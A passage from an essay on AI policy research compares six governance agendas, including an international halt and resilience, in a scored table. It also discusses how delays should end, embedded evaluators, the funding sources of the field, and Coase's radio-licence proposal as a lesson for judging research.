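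Kapoor and colleagues could reply that they intend to study inertia, and that it is unfair to expect finished remedies from an organisation first announced in November. Weiss also thought that research most directly affects narrow, low-level decisions, and resilience consists largely of those. Their diagnosis is plausible, but until someone turns it into instructions for a particular body, it is likely to be endorsed in speeches but change few decisions.

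### How the agendas compare

The table lists a halt and a slowdown separately because their prospects differ so much. It omits the criterion of strong evidence, on which all six proposals would score "Partly". Nobody can yet know how long the decisions would last, so the final column names the instrument each proposal would probably need.

| Agenda | Pending choice | Ready remedy | Good timing | Trusted carrier | Tolerable to the powerful | Likely instrument |
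|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for regulators | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Standards and test methods |
| International halt | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Treaty |
| Paced slowdown | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Federal law, then a treaty |
| Evidence for policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disclosure law |
| Power and accountability | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | State and local rules |
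| Resilience | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Many separate rules |

These scores are predictions, and some of them could easily be wrong. They are also less independent than they look, because Bommasani and Narayanan helped write both the evidence agenda and the resilience agenda, so any blind spots they have affect both rows.

### Questions without answers

The openings of 2026 and 2027 raise several practical questions that none of these agendas seems to settle.

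One question is how a delay should end. If Congress requires a company to wait 90 days before using a stronger model to build the next, someone has to decide what evaluators should learn in that time and what happens if they find a problem on day 85. If the company could resume automatically on day 90, the finding would be useless. But a delay that continues until the company proves its model safe could last indefinitely, because nobody has a test that could prove that. The NIH's first recombinant DNA rules were slow to change because they had no procedure for amendments.

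Another concerns evaluators embedded in AI companies. They would see confidential work every day, much as RAND's researchers did at the Air Force, and might come to depend on the company's goodwill. A law would have to specify who pays them, who can dismiss them, and what they may tell regulators or the public without the company's permission. Researchers have studied how to give outsiders access to models, but such access would not by itself keep evaluators independent.

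Britain needs to know what to do if the United States or China refuses to join the Compact. It could weaken the text until everyone signs, or start with a smaller group of willing countries. A smaller group might leave out the countries where companies build the most advanced models. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a study included in Hatz's review, also warn that clubs of technologically advanced states can deepen global inequality, a criticism also made of the nuclear system. Countries without leading AI companies may want something in return for signing, such as access to models or help with cyber defence, and somebody should work out what would be enough.

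Finally, nobody knows how much any of these rules would reduce accidents. Barnard and Robertson found many case studies of regulation in other industries, but they knew of no work estimating the average effect of a new federal agency on accident rates, and they admit that good data are scarce. Even a rough estimate would help legislators choose among audits, liability and standards, and it would not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

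### When AI moves faster than the research

The study of synthetic DNA took 20 months. AI and politics can both change a great deal in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that during the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses".

Some of the questions Barnard and Robertson listed have remained more useful than others. They asked whether the Department of Homeland Security could be improved, because Biden's order had given it an important role in AI, but the question lost most of its urgency when Trump revoked the order. They also asked whether companies' safety policies would become the basis for law, which California largely answered in 2025. Their questions about how to stop companies from gaming tests and how well non-binding standards work are as useful as when they wrote them.

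Researchers can partly protect their findings from going out of date by studying things that change slowly, such as which agency has authority, how a rule should update itself and how organisations respond to inspection. For things that change quickly, they can repeat the same measurement. Kapoor and colleagues run open-ended tests of whether AI can do its own research, and plan to repeat them with each generation of models. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. That finding may be out of date by the time a committee hears about it, so the plan to repeat the tests matters more than the first result.

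Narayanan and Kapoor have also had to adapt their own work. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offered an alternative to treating AI as a potential superintelligence. By November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani had made measuring progress towards self-improving AI the first item on their agenda. They still expect institutions to determine the pace of change, but they now want early warning in case that expectation is wrong.

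Slow research is less of a problem than it seems, because governments are often slow even when the technology changes quickly. Researchers proposed checks on rented computing power almost six years before the Commerce Department acted. Researchers who finish a study before officials are interested have time to improve it. The main risk is that they start a study when a chance to influence policy arises and finish after it has passed.

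### Who pays for the research

A few funders support a large share of this field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant and has also funded GovAI and MIRI. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. AI companies now provide money too. According to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". When OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025, it planned to split the money between health and AI resilience, so resilience may get considerably less. Even a tenth of the $25 billion would be an enormous sum for policy research.

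Concentrated funding can help. Carnegie's grants brought together the researchers and senators who later worked on securing Soviet weapons, and small donors acting separately might not have done this.

Researchers may avoid questions their funders would dislike, often without anyone asking them to. A resilience researcher who hopes for money from OpenAI's foundation may find it easier to study hospitals than to ask whether OpenAI should delay a model. Political opponents can also use funding ties to dismiss sound work, as critics of the chip controls have done. Even a researcher with no company money may work on a question a company chose. Anthropic, for example, chose the five principles that many people will now study, much as the Air Force chose the question for RAND.

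Disclosure helps readers but does not change which questions get funded. Funders could also arrange independent checks, as the FCC did for its auctions. For example, a foundation could pay a critic of its favourite policy to review the supporting research before officials see it. Government money would give researchers another source of support, but it would also make them dependent on the government. The AI Security Institute, for instance, might find it hard to publish evidence that the prime minister's Compact would not work.

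### Work that would have failed the test

Judging research by its prospects can mean rejecting valuable ideas. A funder who relied on the seven traits in 1959 would have rejected Ronald Coase's proposal to sell radio licences, one of the most valuable ideas in communications policy. Officials did not take the proposal seriously at the time, and it would have scored about as badly as MIRI's proposed halt does now.

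Coase's example is misleading on its own, because the other proposals that officials laughed at in 1959 are mostly forgotten. His work also needed Kwerel and Felker, who turned it into a narrower proposal 26 years later, and other economists, who then designed the auction. A funder can look for the same signs in foundational AI research, such as whether anyone in a government has begun to use its ideas, or whether someone has found a smaller version that would be worth adopting on its own. Verification already has a smaller version, which is to check a few companies during a short delay.

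In 2020, GovAI defended early work on other grounds, describing much of AI governance as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a rare chance to create institutions that last. This is a good reason for some people to work on questions that no official has asked, but not for everyone to do so, because institutions also need people who can draft a clause at short notice.

The comparison with Coase offers little comfort to researchers who think time is short. Radio auctions worked about as well in 1994 as they would have in 1959, and the delay mainly wasted money. MIRI's researchers think governments may have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe, so being proved right after 35 years would not help them.
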